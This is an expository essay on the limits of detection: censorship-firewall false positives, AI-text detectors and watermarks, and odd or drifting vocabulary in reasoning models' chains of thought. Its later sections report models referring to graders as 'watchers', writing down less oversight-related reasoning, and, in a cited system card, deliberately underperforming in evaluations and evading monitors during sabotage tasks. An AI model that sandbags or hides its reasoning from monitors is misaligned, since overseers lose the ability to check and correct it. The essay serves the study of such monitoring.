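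A false-positive rate of 0.6% is high for a firewall that filters a whole country's traffic. If one connection in 10,000 came from a censorship tool and the firewall caught every one, it would block about 60 innocent connections for each correct one. The firewall limited the number of innocent connections it blocked by applying the rules only to certain addresses, mostly at companies that rent out servers, and by blocking only about 26% of the suspicious connections to those addresses. In the test, 98% of the 5.5 million addresses were unaffected.

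Tools for evading censorship often run on rented servers, so concentrating on those servers' addresses should raise the share of alarms that are correct. Blocking only a random fraction of suspicious connections reduces correct and false alarms by the same factor, so that share stays the same. It also does little to protect people who connect repeatedly. Someone who makes ten suspicious connections has about a 95% chance of losing at least one, whether or not they are using such a tool.

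The 0.6% comes from applying rules inferred from outside the firewall to traffic on an American campus, so the rate in China could be different. Wu and colleagues have evidence that they inferred the rules well: they sent 442,928 different packet openings that their version would have blocked through the real firewall, which let only one through. But they had no list of all the encrypted connections in China, so they couldn't measure the firewall's detection rate. In later slides, they report that this blocking stopped on March 15, 2023, five days after Xi Jinping's re-election as president. They place it on a timeline of political events, but the reason remains unknown.

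### AI-text detectors outside the laboratory

Schools and publishers that use AI-text detectors rarely learn who really wrote a text, so they can't calculate how often the detectors are wrong. One solution is to test a detector on writing from before ChatGPT, where any text it labels as AI-written is a false positive. The 2026 study of college admissions essays did this for Pangram and GPTZero. Its essays came from real applications, which makes it a stronger test than one that uses texts written for an experiment.

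Old essays show only the false-positive rate, and even that may have changed because applicants now use grammar tools and translators that rewrite whole sentences. Detectors may flag the resulting essays even if the ideas and most of the wording are the applicant's own.

The detection rate is harder to measure. If a share π of current essays is AI-written, the detector flags a share

flagged = d · π + f · (1 − π),

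where d is the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Suppose a college finds that a detector flags 12% of its essays, and a test on old essays gives f = 1%. If d is 90%, about 12% of the essays are AI-written. If applicants reword their essays so heavily that d falls to 50%, the true share is about 22%. The college sees 12% in both cases. It can use a detection rate from laboratory tests, but those tests may not include the models and rewriting tools that its applicants use.

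Watermarks in use pose a similar problem. Google's comparison of about 20 million Gemini responses in a live product measured whether users liked the marked text, but not how much of it a detector could still recognize after people had edited it. To measure that, an auditor would need a detector with the secret key and edited texts known to come from Gemini. A text without a watermark might come from a person, another company's model or a marked response that someone rewrote.

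### Strange words in released models' reasoning

The reasoning of OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, contains phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, a forum post about such language, led to a long debate over how common it is and what it means. One skeptic suspected that the published examples were extremely selective, but accepted that the strange words were common after a reply cited a study in which o3 used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as it appears in ordinary web text.

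A histogram with web text as its reference would detect o3's repeated phrases at once, but it wouldn't show what they do. They may do nothing, since training usually rewards correct answers and useless habits can survive in a model's reasoning if they don't interfere with those answers. According to a participant who had worked on the study, the phrases appeared mainly after safety training and were more common in answers to science questions than in tests for scheming. If they were a code for hiding bad intentions, they would probably be more common in the scheming tests.

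Another explanation is shorthand. The original post examines DeepSeek V3.2, whose reasoning becomes terser as it goes on, perhaps because its training penalized length. But the abbreviations often save nothing. "Dog" is one token for the model and "Dg" is two, and a passage that took 92 tokens in shorthand took 89 with the words written out. According to the post, the model is imitating people's hurried notes, not inventing a more efficient language. The post also cites a model that made a Chinese spelling mistake people easily make when typing on a phonetic keyboard.

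Familiar words may also gradually change their meaning, which is more worrying. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked o3's vocabulary through a part of its training that came before safety training. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" became more frequent and increasingly referred to whoever might be checking or grading the model, rather than to anything in the task. The researchers had to read a lot of reasoning to notice this, because these words, unlike "disclaim", don't look out of place. A frequency count might show that "watchers" had become more common, but not that its meaning had changed.

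This drift resembles the jargon on criminal forums, but nothing suggests that the model intended to hide anything. A monitor that searches for the word "grader" misses "watchers" either way. Cantreader's method could in principle help, because an auditor could compare a word's neighbors in reasoning from early and late in training if the word occurred often enough.

Some reasoning may leave nothing for a monitor to read. In one test, where o3 could falsify a log, the share of samples with reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% late in this training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing such thoughts down. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions a 2024 experiment in which rows of dots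 worked in place of readable reasoning. The dots themselves would give a monitor no information about the model's steps.

The evidence from later models is mixed. A participant in the forum debate quotes the system card (a developer's safety report) for GPT-5.3-Codex, which reports that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. These words often fitted the meaning of the surrounding English, so a bilingual reader could undo much of the relabeling. They were more common when the reasoning had broken down into repetition, which suggests a malfunction more than a code.

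In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented its models' difficulty in shaping their reasoning on request as reassuring, because a model that can't do this should also find it hard to hide a message in its reasoning. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking shaped its reasoning as requested in only 0.3% of attempts when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long.

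Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a change in the other direction, finding that Astra controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes escaped notice during sabotage tasks. OpenAI says it has seen no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and infers that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

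How reassuring this is depends on how OpenAI looked. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers accompany every claim about overseeing a model's reasoning with a short statement that defines the property they claim, identifies the text they examined and explains how the evidence supports the claim. The search method matters especially for hidden messages, because a search for strange words and a test of the steganographic gap could give different answers.
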